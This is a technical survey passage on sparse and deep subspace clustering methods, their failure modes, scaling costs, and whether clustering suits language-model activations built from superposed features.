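Elhamifar and Vidal (2011), in *Sparse Manifold Clustering and Embedding*, keep the sparse coefficients but make distant points expensive. For a data point x_i, let u_j be the vector of length 1 that points from x_i towards x_j, and let q_j be the distance between them divided by the sum of the distances from x_i to all the other points. The method solves

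minimise λ Σⱼ qⱼ|cⱼ| + ½‖Σⱼ cⱼuⱼ‖² subject to Σⱼ cⱼ = 1

The first term is an ℓ1 norm that penalizes distant points more. The second is small when the weighted directions cancel, which happens when x_i lies close to the flat set through the chosen points. If the directions were not scaled to length 1, the second term would be small for any very close neighbours, even if they all lay on the same side. The condition on the sum prevents every coefficient from being zero.

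The point on the lower half circle 20° from its left end has two adjacent points on its own curve, each 0.17 away, in almost opposite directions. With weights of ½ each, these directions cancel except for a remainder of length 0.09 due to the curvature. The nearest point on the upper curve is 0.83 away, almost five times as far. At λ = 10, the solution gives the two adjacent points weights of ½ each and every other point zero, whereas the affine ℓ1 method would use the upper curve.

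The number of neighbours also gives an estimate of the local dimension. On a d-dimensional manifold, d + 1 well-placed neighbours are enough to span a flat set that passes close to the point, so two neighbours suggest a curve and three suggest a surface. The estimate can differ from point to point, so the analyst does not have to supply a dimension or assume that all the manifolds have the same one.

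If we divide each coefficient by the corresponding distance and rescale the results to sum to one, we get weights that approximately reproduce x_i from its neighbours. Spectral clustering on a graph with these weights separates the manifolds. Within each cluster, further eigenvectors of the same kind of graph give each point a few coordinates, which form the embedding. A half circle needs only one coordinate, which orders the points from one end to the other.

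Older embedding methods start instead by joining each point to a fixed number K of nearest neighbours. Elhamifar and Vidal, in *Learning All by Selecting A Few*, show why this is risky when there are several manifolds. In photographs of two people under changing light, 3.9% of images had a nearest neighbour that showed the other person. The share with at least one such neighbour among the K nearest was 23.4% for K = 3 and 64.8% for K = 10. Their method separated the two people and then arranged each person's photographs by the direction of the light and the illumination.

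### Close curves and thin samples

The method still depends on a point's own manifold being closer than the others. Suppose two straight stretches of curve run parallel at a distance g, with points spaced h apart on each and directly opposite one another. For a point in the middle of one stretch, the directions to the two adjacent points cancel, and the average distance to them is h. A false edge to the opposite point appears exactly when g is smaller than h, because moving a little weight to that point then lowers the distance penalty by more than it raises the other term.

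Spirals are harder because a point can lie between two arms of another spiral. The points opposite it on those arms then cancel each other just as well as its neighbours on its own spiral do. If the points on the other spiral are also closer, they get all the weight.

A point at the end of a curve can be linked to the wrong curve, even when the curves are well separated. At (0, 0.5), the left end of the lower half circle, all the nearby points on the same curve lie below, so no point on that curve can cancel their downward direction. With λ = 10, almost half of the coefficient weight goes to a point near the top of the upper curve. Spectral clustering can probably tolerate one false edge at each end, but holes in the data create more ends where false edges can form.

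For years the method had no theoretical guarantee. In 2024, Shinde, Ding and colleagues, in *Geometric Analysis of Nonlinear Manifold Clustering*, proved one for a related problem, which penalises weights that do not sum to one instead of forbidding them:

minimise Σⱼ wⱼ|cⱼ| + (λ/2)[‖x_i − Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ‖² + η(1 − Σⱼ cⱼ)²]

Here w_j increases with the distance from x_i to x_j, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The solution uses only points from the correct manifold if the manifold is sampled densely enough near x_i, the other manifolds are far enough away, and λ lies in a certain range.

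Curvature determines how dense the sample must be. Let 1/κ be the radius of the circle that matches the bend at x_i, and let ρ be the distance within which x_i has d + 1 neighbours on its own manifold. If ρ is not too large for the manifold's shape, the distance from x_i to the flat set through those neighbours is at most

1/κ − √(1/κ² − ρ²)

For the half circles, the error is 0.015 at 10° spacing and 0.004 at 5°, so doubling the number of points cuts it to about a quarter. The separation condition is a weighted form of the earlier requirement μ < r, and reduces to it when the weights are equal and there is no curvature. Under the weighted condition, an outside point may score higher against the dual direction if it is farther away.

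Meeting the conditions takes many samples, even for simple shapes. Shinde and colleagues placed points on two knotted closed curves in a 100-dimensional space. With 40 points on one curve and 120 or 150 on the other, no λ they tried satisfied all the conditions for the points they checked. With 160 on the second curve, some values did. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with fewer points. An analyst also can't use them to choose λ, because computing the allowed range requires knowing which points belong to which manifold.

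The same researchers tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They clustered the output of CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text, rather than the pixels. The original method grouped 86.9% of the images correctly and the relaxed one 96.1%, compared with 85.8% for the elastic net, which assumes flat subspaces. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the figures were 68.6%, 69.8% and 66.6%.

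### Deep subspace clustering networks

Another approach is to map the points so that each curve becomes flat. For two circles of radius 1 and 2 with the same centre, adding x² + y² as a third coordinate puts the circles in separate horizontal planes, at heights 1 and 4. The least-squares error in self-expression depends on the data only through inner products, so self-expression can use such a map without computing the new coordinates. It only needs a kernel, a function that gives the inner products of the mapped points. But the analyst has to choose the kernel, and Ji and colleagues object that researchers do this largely by trial and error.

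They train a neural network to find the map instead. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns each data point x_i into a vector z_i, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x_i from it. Between the two they insert a self-expressive layer, which replaces each z_i by a combination of the others. The layer's weights are the coefficient matrix C. If Z has the vectors z_i as its columns and X̂ contains the rebuilt data, the loss is

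½‖X − X̂‖_F² + λ₁‖C‖_p + (λ₂/2)‖Z − ZC‖_F²

The penalty on C is either the ℓ1 norm or one based on squared coefficients. The last term trains the encoder to place the points where they can represent one another. After training, spectral clustering on C gives the groups.

The layer has one weight for every pair of points. For the 2,432 photographs in the Yale B face dataset, that is 5.9 million weights, compared with about 15,000 in the encoder and decoder combined. Ji and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder alone first, then add the layer and train the full network on the whole dataset at once.

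They reported that, with all 38 people in the face dataset, the version with squared coefficients misclassified 2.67% of the photographs, compared with 11.64% for the best of the other methods they ran and 27.51% for sparse subspace clustering. On turntable photographs of 20 objects, its error was 5.34%, about a third of that of the best other method. They also ran sparse subspace clustering on the vectors from the autoencoder alone. This barely helped on the faces, where the error was 25.33%, and they took this as confirmation that the gains came from training all the parts together.

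### How the embedding can collapse

Haeffele, You and Vidal (2020), in *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering*, show that minimizing the loss often does not favor a union of subspaces. Dividing the encoder's output by 100 and multiplying the decoder's first layer of weights by 100 leaves the reconstructed data unchanged but makes ‖Z − ZC‖_F² 10,000 times smaller. Shrinking C and correcting for it in the decoder removes the penalty on C in the same way. For most of the networks in use, rescaling can bring the whole self-expressive part of the loss arbitrarily close to zero, however the points are arranged. The loss then has no minimum, and training amounts to fitting an ordinary autoencoder.

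Requiring Z to have at least a certain total size stops the shrinking but leads to a worse arrangement. To see why, suppose the encoder places all the points on one line, at distances 1 ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ ≥ … from the origin. The furthest point is cheapest to represent by the second furthest, with a coefficient of size 1/p₂. Every other point can use the furthest one, with a coefficient equal to its own distance. The total ℓ1 norm is

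1/p₂ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + …

This total is smallest, at 2, when p₂ = 1 and all the later distances are zero. Haeffele and colleagues prove that no other kind of arrangement has a total this low when self-expression is exact. The best embedding has two points that are copies of each other, possibly with opposite signs, and sends all the rest to the origin. An ideal embedding of 100 points of length 1 on separate subspaces has a total of at least 100, because the absolute values of each point's coefficients must sum to at least 1.

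Other choices fail in different ways. With the nuclear norm or the Frobenius norm, the best embedding puts all the points on a single line. Requiring every z_i to have the same length keeps the points away from the origin, but each point then coincides with at least one other, up to sign. The self-expressive loss doesn't require these coinciding points to come from the same cluster, and the graph can have any number of connected components from 1 to N/2.

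The decoder does not prevent this, even though it has to rebuild the original data. It only has to distinguish a finite number of points, which it can do however close together they are. Haeffele and colleagues construct simple networks with one hidden layer that map all the points into an arbitrarily small region and still decode every one exactly.

They also trained a small network on 100 noiseless points from two parabolas in the plane, fixing the total size of Z. Almost all the points ended up near the origin, apart from two on a common line, and two entries dominated C. These theorems describe the solution with the lowest loss, but a network that starts from a trained autoencoder and stops after a set number of steps may never reach it. The critique therefore also needed evidence from the original experiments.

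### The face experiments run again

Haeffele and colleagues repeated those experiments with the code Ji and colleagues had released. Before spectral clustering, this code sets small coefficients in C to zero, applies the shape interaction matrix to C, and raises the entries to a power. The table gives the accuracy with and without these steps for clustering the raw images, the vectors from an autoencoder trained alone, and the output of the full network.

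| Dataset | Post-processing | Raw images | Autoencoder alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale B, 38 people | Yes | 94.40% | 97.12% | 96.79% |
| Yale B, 38 people | No | 68.71% | 71.96% | 59.09% |
| 100 turntable objects | Yes | 66.47% | 68.26% | 64.96% |
| 100 turntable objects | No | 47.51% | 44.84% | 45.67% |
| ORL, 40 people | Yes | 78.12% | 83.43% | 84.10% |
| ORL, 40 people | No | 72.68% | 73.73% | 73.50% |

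The full network is never more than 0.9 percentage points ahead of the autoencoder alone, and on the faces without post-processing it is 13 points behind. On ORL, which has only 400 photographs, its lead of 0.67 points amounts to about three images. Post-processing adds between 5 and 38 points, and it helps the raw images too. The network did achieve a low error on Yale B, but mostly through steps that could also be applied to ordinary subspace clustering. The weak result for autoencoder vectors in the original comparison is therefore little evidence of the value of joint training.

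### Adding a term against collapse

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring a Principled Framework for Deep Subspace Clustering*, accept this criticism and change the loss. Their method, PRO-DSC, solves

minimise −½ log det(I + αZᵀZ) + (γ/2)‖Z − ZC‖_F² + β r(C) subject to ‖Z‖_F² = N

where r(C) is a penalty on the coefficients. The new first term rewards embeddings that spread over many directions. The log-determinant equals the sum of log(1 + ασ²) over the singular values σ of Z. Suppose α = 1 and the squared singular values add up to 100. If they are all in one direction, the sum is log 101, or about 4.6. If ten directions share them equally, it is 10 log 11, or about 24. Collapsing onto a line therefore carries a heavy cost.

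If the self-expressive term is too strong, it can still win. Let m be the dimension of the embedding and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of (I − C)(I − C)ᵀ. Meng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed C whose eigenvectors align with those of the embedding, the best Z uses all the dimensions available to it if

γ < α² / (λ_max(α + min(m/N, 1)))

They also prove that this alignment holds at the joint optimum of Z and C. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy dropped sharply around this limit, as the theorem predicts.

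An embedding that fills all its dimensions need not be a union of subspaces. A further theorem states that the method favours perpendicular subspaces, one for each block of points, if a particular sum approaches zero. The sum adds the products of matching entries of (I − C)(I − C)ᵀ and ZᵀZ over pairs of points in different blocks. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show in general when the sum will approach zero, though they observed it falling during training on CIFAR-10. The theorem also allows any division of the points into blocks, so it does not guarantee that the blocks match the real categories.

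On curved synthetic data, PRO-DSC produced perpendicular flat groups in both cases tested, while the older loss squeezed the points onto a closed curve or into a few spots. The main tests on photographs are less direct because they start from CLIP's output rather than pixels. The table gives the accuracy of several methods on that output. CPP, a deep clustering method that Chu and colleagues published in 2024, also uses a log-determinant.

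| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 15 dog breeds | ImageNet, 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83.5% | 52.8% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Elastic net | 95.4% | 67.0% | 57.9% | 59.7% |
| Ji and colleagues' network | 78.5% | 39.2% | 40.5% | Out of memory |
| CPP | 96.8% | 75.4% | 83.0% | 62.0% |
| PRO-DSC | 97.2% | 77.3% | 84.0% | 65.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the features PRO-DSC starts from already separate most of the images correctly. K-means groups 83.5% of them correctly, and the elastic net comes within two points of the best result without further training of the features. The dog breeds are a better test, since the flat methods do poorly on them and PRO-DSC leads the elastic net by 26 points.

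Removing the log-determinant lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 56.9%, well below k-means on the same input. Removing the self-expressive term lowered it to 69.6%. The penalty r(C), which by default favours a graph with the required number of pieces, mattered much less. Replacing it with the ℓ1 norm, the nuclear norm or the squared Frobenius norm, or leaving it out, gave accuracies between 96.7% and 97.0%. For fixed data, the choice among these penalties determines which arrangements of subspaces the method can separate, but here the network can move the points into an arrangement that works with any of them. Because the network can move the points, perpendicular subspaces in the output are weak evidence that the original data had that structure.

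A second network generates the coefficients, so PRO-DSC can train on small batches and then process images outside the training set. In the reported timing comparison on ImageNet, it took 90 seconds, compared with 1,441 for CPP.

Small differences between these methods may not mean much. Meng and colleagues measured 95.4% for the elastic net on CIFAR-10, whereas the comparison by Shinde and colleagues uses an earlier figure of 85.8%, also for CLIP's output. With the higher figure, the advantage of Shinde and colleagues' relaxed manifold method over a flat one shrinks from ten points to less than one. CPP's score also differs between the two comparisons, at 96.8% in one and 97.4% in the other, and the higher score would put it ahead of PRO-DSC on that dataset. On the dog breeds, a discrepancy of just over one point would reverse the order of CPP and PRO-DSC but would not close the gap to the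 elastic net.

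## Computing the clustering for millions of points

Most of the experiments so far used a few thousand points. Abdolali and colleagues put the practical limit of the original sparse subspace clustering algorithm at about 10,000 points. A collection of language-model activations can easily contain 100 million.

Three steps dominate the algorithm's running time and memory use. First, it solves N sparse problems, each with N − 1 unknown coefficients, which takes a standard solver on the order of N³ + N²D operations in total. Second, it stores the coefficients in a matrix that, if dense, has N² entries, or 39 gigabytes for 70,000 images at eight bytes per entry. Third, spectral clustering needs eigenvectors of an N × N matrix, and a full decomposition takes on the order of N³ operations. Mrabah, Melki and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoomSC* that speeding up the first step alone does not reduce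 the memory or computation needed for the other two.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) replaces each ℓ1 problem with a short greedy search. To represent x_i, it does the following:

1. Set the residual q to x_i, and start with no neighbours.
2. Find the data point, other than x_i, with the largest absolute inner product with q, and add it to the neighbours.
3. Project x_i onto the span of the neighbours, and set q to the part left over.
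4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q is nearly zero or the number of neighbours reaches a limit. The coefficients of the last projection become c_i.

The greedy choice can go wrong where ℓ1 minimisation does not. In the earlier example of two planes that share a line, the horizontal point at 20° has an inner product of 0.87 with each of its two companions, but 0.93 with the vertical point at 10°. OMP therefore picks the vertical point first, then the companion at 50°, and finally the vertical point at 100° to cancel the first point's height. This gives the mixed combination, which has an ℓ1 norm of 1.20. ℓ1 minimisation selects the correct combination because its norm is lower, at 1.15.

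You, Robinson and Vidal (2015) prove in *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* that if the subspaces are independent and OMP runs until the residual is zero, any points it picks from outside x_i's subspace end up with zero coefficients. For other arrangements, their guarantee uses the residuals, scaled to unit length, that OMP would produce for x_i if it could pick only from x_i's own subspace. If every outside point's absolute inner product with each of these directions is below the inradius r, OMP never picks an outside point. The ℓ1 condition μ < r has the same form but involves only one dual direction per point. OMP can have up to d residual directions, so its condition is usually harder to meet. For random subspaces, the two methods have the same limit on d, but OMP's guaranteed probability of success is slightly lower.

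The largest test in that paper had 99,990 synthetic points on five six-dimensional subspaces of a nine-dimensional space. The ℓ1 solver was too slow to run on more than 6,000 points, and at that size OMP was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. OMP's graph had more false edges and was less connected, and its clusters were less accurate, but the accuracy gap narrowed as the number of points grew.

On images, OMP was sometimes more accurate as well as faster.

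| Data | OMP accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy | OMP time | ℓ1 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 handwritten digits | 83.6% | 83.0% | 3 s | 20 s |
| 6,000 handwritten digits | 91.3% | 85.6% | 761 s | 13,605 s |
| Faces of 10 people | 86.1% | 91.9% | 8 s | 228 s |
| Faces of 38 people | 77.6% | 69.0% | 109 s | 1,851 s |

OMP's lead on the 6,000 digits is surprising, because it gave 33% of its coefficient weight to images of the wrong digit, compared with 16% for ℓ1 minimisation. OMP lost that lead when You and colleagues clustered all 70,000 digits while testing their elastic-net solver. Its accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 92.5% for ℓ1 minimisation. A shortage of edges cannot fully explain OMP's low accuracy, because it used ten neighbours per image, and a nearest-neighbour graph with only eight reached 85.0%.

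Chen, Li and Gu (2017), in *Active Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Sparse Subspace Clustering*, found that with noise it is better to stop well before d neighbours, because later choices are more often wrong. In their simulations, about d/3 steps worked best. They also removed some points from the pool of possible neighbours once those points had their own representations, and moved each point slightly away from the neighbours it had chosen. Together these changes lowered the error for 38 people from 28.7% to 22.3%. However, removing points is risky when a subspace has few of them.

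OMP also performs worse when all the data share a direction. Hashemi and Vikalo (2017), in *Accelerated Sparse Subspace Clustering*, added a random multiple of one fixed vector to every point. This made points from different subspaces more alike, and OMP's performance fell sharply. Their variant chooses the points that would shrink the residual most after refitting, instead of those with the largest inner products. In tests with up to 5,000 points, it remained accurate and was nearly as fast as OMP.

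### An active-set solver for the elastic net

Elastic net solvers can also avoid problems with N unknowns. As described earlier, the elastic net solution uses only the points in two opposite caps of the sphere, centred on the directions of the scaled error δ and −δ. The solver by You and colleagues finds these caps iteratively. It solves the problem on a small set of candidate points, computes δ from the result, and checks which points in the full dataset lie in the resulting caps. Those points become the new candidates. When the caps contain no new points, the current solution is exactly the solution for the full dataset.

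The search always ends because the objective falls whenever new points enter, so no set of candidates can repeat. In practice, You and colleagues stopped after two rounds because further rounds did not improve the clustering.

The solver clustered the 70,000 digits with 93.8% accuracy in 28 minutes, including the time for spectral clustering. A general-purpose ℓ1 solver took 1,350 minutes, and four other methods ran out of memory with 16 gigabytes available.

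The largest dataset had 581,012 points, each describing a patch of forest with 54 measurements. The elastic net reached 53.5% accuracy in about 24 hours, and OMP reached 48.76% in 13 hours. The most common of the seven forest types makes up 48.76% of the data, so OMP did no better than putting every point in one cluster, and the elastic net did only a little better. The test shows that the computation is feasible at this size, but not that the clusters are useful.

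Both OMP and the active-set solver still compare every point with every other point at each step, so their cost grows with N².

### Choosing exemplars

One way to avoid the N² comparisons is to represent every point using the same small set of data points, called exemplars. *A Scalable Exemplar-based Subspace Clustering Algorithm for Class-Imbalanced Data* (You, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposes searching for the subset that represents all the points with the smallest ℓ1 norms. An extended version, *Self-Representation Based Unsupervised Exemplar Selection in a Union of Subspaces*, describes a farthest-first search that repeatedly adds the point that the current exemplars represent worst.

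Farthest-first search helps when some clusters are much smaller than others. Suppose 990 points lie on a plane and 10 on a line perpendicular to it. A random sample of three points has only a 3% chance of including one from the line, but the first three exemplars chosen by farthest-first search always include one. If the first two exemplars span the plane, no combination of them can produce a point on the line, so the third must come from the line. If one of the first two is on the line, the third comes from the plane. For independent subspaces in general, the search selects enough exemplars from every subspace, however few points it contains. Chong You and colleagues report better results than other subspace clustering methods on two large, unbalanced image datasets.

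Searching for the worst-represented points also tends to select outliers before ordinary points from rare subspaces, because the search favours points whose coefficients have a large ℓ1 norm, and Soltanolkotabi and Candès use the same property to detect outliers. The guarantee for independent subspaces is of limited use for language-model activations, which probably contain too many subspaces for all of them to be independent.

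### Anchors, samples and small batches

Anchor methods also represent all the data using a few points, but they usually choose typical points rather than ones that are hard to represent. The anchors that Abdolali and colleagues used to counter over-segmentation also make computation grow only in proportion to N. Spreading the anchors across the data helps somewhat. With 300 anchors divided among three graphs, accuracy was 98% for spread-out anchors and 94% for random ones.

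Clustering a random sample and then assigning the remaining points to the resulting clusters takes less computation. Abdolali and colleagues object that the unsampled points then don't influence how the clusters are formed. *Selective Sampling-based Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering* builds its sample gradually, adding points that would improve the representations of other points.

Mrabah and colleagues compared several of these methods on up to 500,000 synthetic points. At 500,000 points, the selective method took about 1,054 seconds and was almost perfectly accurate, while a fast anchor method took 125 seconds and reached about 94% accuracy. On real face images of 38 people, neither exceeded 23%, while least-squares regression, which penalizes squared coefficients, reached 96%. One possible reason is that there were too few anchors, since 38 nine-dimensional subspaces need at least 380.

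In its developers' tests, LoomSC took 362 seconds on the 500,000 points and classified at least 99.8% correctly. It writes the coefficient matrix as PPᵀ, where P has N rows and only m columns, and never computes the full product. The graph's weights are the squared entries of PPᵀ, so the eigenvectors can be computed from a matrix with m(m + 1)/2 rows, regardless of N. But m must be at least the number of clusters, so 10,000 clusters would need a matrix with about 50 million rows. LoomSC's guarantee against false edges, like those of other low-rank methods, covers only independent subspaces.

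Deep networks trained in small batches can still need the full N × N coefficient matrix. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A mini-batch training strategy for deep subspace clustering networks*, store the latest encoded version of every image, so each training step encodes only one batch. This matched full-dataset training on most of their benchmarks, but they kept the N × N matrix and tested fewer than 10,000 images. PRO-DSC avoids storing that matrix during training, but Mrabah and colleagues note that it still builds the full matrix for the final clustering.

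### The cost for 100 million activations

Suppose we want to cluster N = 10⁸ activations with D = 4,096. The data alone take up 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per number. A dense coefficient matrix would have 10¹⁶ entries and take up 40 petabytes. Sparsity solves this storage problem, because with ten nonzero coefficients per point there are only 10⁹ to store, which take up about 8 gigabytes including their positions.

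Finding those coefficients is much harder. One step of OMP computes an inner product for every pair of points, and each inner product takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

2N²D = 2 × 10¹⁶ × 4,096 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 57 hours for one step and 24 days for ten. That is slow but possible, especially with many accelerators. Using 10⁵ exemplars instead of all 10⁸ points reduces the computation a thousandfold, to about three and a half minutes per step.

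Choosing the exemplars can take more computation than using them. If farthest-first search solved a new optimization problem for every point after each addition, it would solve 10¹³ problems. Adding an exemplar never increases the objective value for representing a point, so the search can skip any point whose last computed value is below the current highest. The amount of computation this avoids depends on the data.

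Once the exemplars are chosen, spectral clustering takes most of the computation if there are many clusters. For L clusters, it needs L eigenvectors with 10⁸ entries each. With L = 100, these take up 40 gigabytes. With L = 10,000, they take up 4 terabytes, and keeping them orthogonal takes about 2NL² = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations in each pass of the eigenvector calculation. One hundred passes take 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than twice as many as ten OMP steps with exemplars.

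Anchor methods can avoid this by connecting points according to the exemplars they share, so that the graph's eigenvectors follow from those of a 10⁵ × 10⁵ matrix. That matrix takes 40 gigabytes, and a full decomposition takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations. We could then run k-means on the exemplars alone and assign every other point to the cluster of the exemplars it uses most. Comparing the points with the exemplars would again take the most time after selection, about half an hour for ten steps. Mixture models avoid pairwise comparisons, and researchers have trained them on activations at this scale.

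### What a sample can miss

Clustering millions of points is therefore manageable, but only if the exemplars cover every subspace. As with anchors, a d-dimensional subspace needs at least d + 1 exemplars, or d if they do not have to represent one another.

A random sample of 10⁵ of the 10⁸ activations keeps one in a thousand. If a ten-dimensional subspace contains 20,000 activations, the sample will almost certainly include at least ten of them, the minimum needed to span it. With 10,000 activations the chance is about 54%, and with 5,000 it is about 3%. Even ten may not be enough. If they point in similar directions, other activations in the subspace will need large coefficients, and exemplars from outside the subspace may represent them with smaller ones.

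The total number of exemplars also limits how many subspaces can be covered. At 11 exemplars per subspace, 10⁵ exemplars can cover at most about 9,000 ten-dimensional subspaces that share no exemplars. Abdolali and colleagues suggest using about ten times as many anchors as the sum of the subspaces' dimensions, which would lower the limit to 1,000.

The algorithm's output doesn't clearly show when a subspace is missing from the sample. The 10⁵ exemplars will probably span all 4,096 dimensions, so every activation is still an exact combination of exemplars, and those from the missing subspace end up in the wrong clusters. An analyst could look for activations whose coefficients have an unusually large ℓ1 norm and add some of them to the exemplars, but would then have to separate the rare subspaces from the outliers.

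## One subspace per point or a sum of many

The number of subspaces the exemplars must cover depends on how features combine within a data point. The methods described so far assume that each point lies in one of L subspaces. Under the superposition hypothesis, a language-model activation is instead a sum of several features, each with its own subspace.

### The two models side by side

Let the columns of B_g be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of feature g, and let z_g contain a point's coordinates in that subspace. Leaving out noise, the union-of-subspaces model gives each point one feature g:

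x = B_g z_g

The sum model gives it a set S of k active features:

x = Σ_{g ∈ S} B_g z_g

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) propose, for language models, a version of the sum model in which the features' subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another. The union-of-subspaces model is the special case of the sum model in which each point uses only one subspace (k = 1). In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out that a mixture of factor analysers makes the same assumption, because it draws each point from a single component.

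Formally, the sum model is also a union of subspaces, because each possible set S of active features spans one subspace. Eldar and Mishali (2008), in *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces*, count C(G, k) such subspaces, where G is the number of features.

For 10,000 two-dimensional features with 50 active at once, this gives about 3 × 10¹³⁵ sets, each spanning up to 100 dimensions. If all sets were equally likely, the chance that at least two of 100 million activations had the same set would be about 10⁻¹²⁰, but self-expression within a 100-dimensional subspace needs at least 101 points in it. Real features occur together in patterns, so some sets are much more common than others, but two activations will still rarely match on all 50 features unless the text repeats.

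However, individual features recur often. Each is active in about 500,000 of the 100 million activations, and about 22% of pairs of activations share at least one feature. There is plenty of data on every feature, but other features are almost always active in the same activations.

### Two circular features

Suppose one feature, such as the day of the week, traces a circle of radius 1 in the plane of the first two coordinates, and another, such as the month, traces a circle of radius 1 in the plane of the last two.

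If exactly one feature is active in each point, each point has the form (cos α, sin α, 0, 0) or (0, 0, cos β, sin β). Clustering then finds the two planes, as in the earlier example of two circles in four dimensions with no offsets.

If both features are always active, every point has the form

(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β)

Let α run from 0° to 170° and β from 0° to 350°, both in steps of 10°, which gives 648 points with no opposite pairs. ℓ1 minimisation writes each point as a combination of four neighbours, which can be data points or their opposites. Each neighbour differs from the point by 10° in one angle and matches it in the other. The similarity graph is therefore a grid that wraps around in both directions, with no gap separating one feature from the other. The points span all four dimensions, so the union-of-subspaces model correctly describes them as one four-dimensional subspace.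 Requesting two clusters forces spectral clustering to cut the grid somewhere, but both features are still active in every point of each cluster.

The sum model does not identify the two planes from these points either, because any two planes that together span the four dimensions can express every point as a sum. Identifying them requires statistical information, such as whether the two angles vary independently. Engels and colleagues use such information to define multidimensional features. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. By this definition, the data contain two features whether the circles appear separately or always together, but clustering finds them only when they appear separately. If α and β were always equal, the points would lie on a single circle in one plane, and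 the data would contain only one feature under this definition.

Now suppose some points have only the first feature, some only the second, and some both. The union-of-subspaces model then needs three subspaces: the two planes and the four-dimensional space that contains them. Wang and colleagues' definition of overlapping subspaces excludes this arrangement.

The outcome depends on how many points have both features. Suppose each circle has 18 points of its own, 10° apart, and we rescale all points to length 1. If we add the 648 points that have both features, ℓ1 minimisation can express each of them using its grid neighbours with an ℓ1 norm of 1.01, whereas using one point from each circle would give a norm of 1.41. The points with a single feature are also expressed using only points from their own circle. The points therefore form three clusters, one for each set of active features, and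 those in which the first feature is active are split between two of them.

With only eight combined points, at angles that are multiples of 90°, neighbours are so far apart that writing one combined point in terms of the others gives an ℓ1 norm of 2. So each combined point is written as a combination of one point from each circle instead. The eight points then connect the two planes, and spectral clustering may no longer separate the two.

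Clustering points by their set of active features can still reveal the individual features if there are few sets. For example, suppose three features A, B and C lie in mutually perpendicular planes and are active two at a time, on the same kind of 10° grid. ℓ1 minimisation separates the three four-dimensional subspaces, and the subspaces for A + B and A + C intersect exactly in the plane of A. But the number of possible sets grows quickly. In a synthetic test by Fel and colleagues, each point was the sum of four out of 128 features, which allows 10.7 million sets, far more than the 300,000 training points.

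### What self-expression selects when features add up

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that self-expression cannot be subspace-preserving for individual features in the sum model, because the combination of other points used to express a point has to reproduce every feature active in it. They also conclude that clustering should group dictionary latents rather than data points, since no data point has a single correct label.

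Instead, self-expression mostly selects points that share a point's largest components. Suppose an activation has length 1 and 50 equally strong, perpendicular features. If another such activation has the same value of one feature, the match adds 1/50, or 0.02, to their inner product. Two unrelated unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.016, so one shared feature is hard to distinguish from chance. But if the token's identity accounts for 40% of the squared length, sharing a token adds 0.40 to the inner product, 20 times as much.

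How often a component occurs also matters. If the 10,000 features are active independently, only about 12 of the 100 million activations will share any particular three of a point's features. Far more will share a common token or topic, so we should expect clusters to form around tokens and contexts. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) did find that mixtures of factor analysers divide activations into narrow groups around one token and broad groups around a theme.

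Such clusters can be meaningful without being the model's basic units. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of a space in which the distance between two sentences reflects how much they differ in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other blue things and to sentences about boats. A method that gives each point one label would put the sentence in only one of these groups, although it belongs to both.

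Keeping the coefficients and skipping the clustering step means that a point doesn't need a single label. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) takes this approach, using matching pursuit over a dictionary of activations. But each dictionary element is then a whole activation, and so a sum of features. In the example with two circles, every point with both features is at distance 1 from the nearest point of the first circle. Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version for two features in perpendicular subspaces. If every representative point lies within ε of the combined shape, and the second feature's contribution always has length at least δ, then every representative point is at least δ − ε away from the first feature's shape.

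Fel and colleagues used a synthetic test to measure how much is lost by using the wrong model. For each of the 128 features, they found the component of a mixture of factor analysers that best predicted when the feature was active. On average, that component reconstructed 38% of the feature's variance. The mixture's responsibilities are probabilities over which single component produced a point, so they cannot represent four components being present at once.

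The mixture had learned much better subspaces than this score reflects. When Fel and colleagues let each point use several of these subspaces and summed the contributions, the average rose to 88%, compared with 99% for a calculation given the correct active subspaces. They sometimes followed this step with a short round of training under the sum model, so part of the gain may come from that. Even so, fitting one subspace per point may be useful for finding candidate subspaces for the sum model.

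### When one subspace per point is close enough

Modeling each point with one subspace can be a good approximation if one feature accounts for most of each activation's length. The other features can then be treated as noise, but the guarantees allow very little noise. Wang and Xu's worst-case noise limit is always below 1/9 of the signal's length, so the main feature would need about 99% of the squared length. In the simulations in *Robust subspace clustering*, random noise 30% as long as the signal caused no false edges, which corresponds to a main feature with about 92% of the squared length. Other features are more harmful than random noise because many points share them. With 50 equally strong features, each has only 2% of the squared length.

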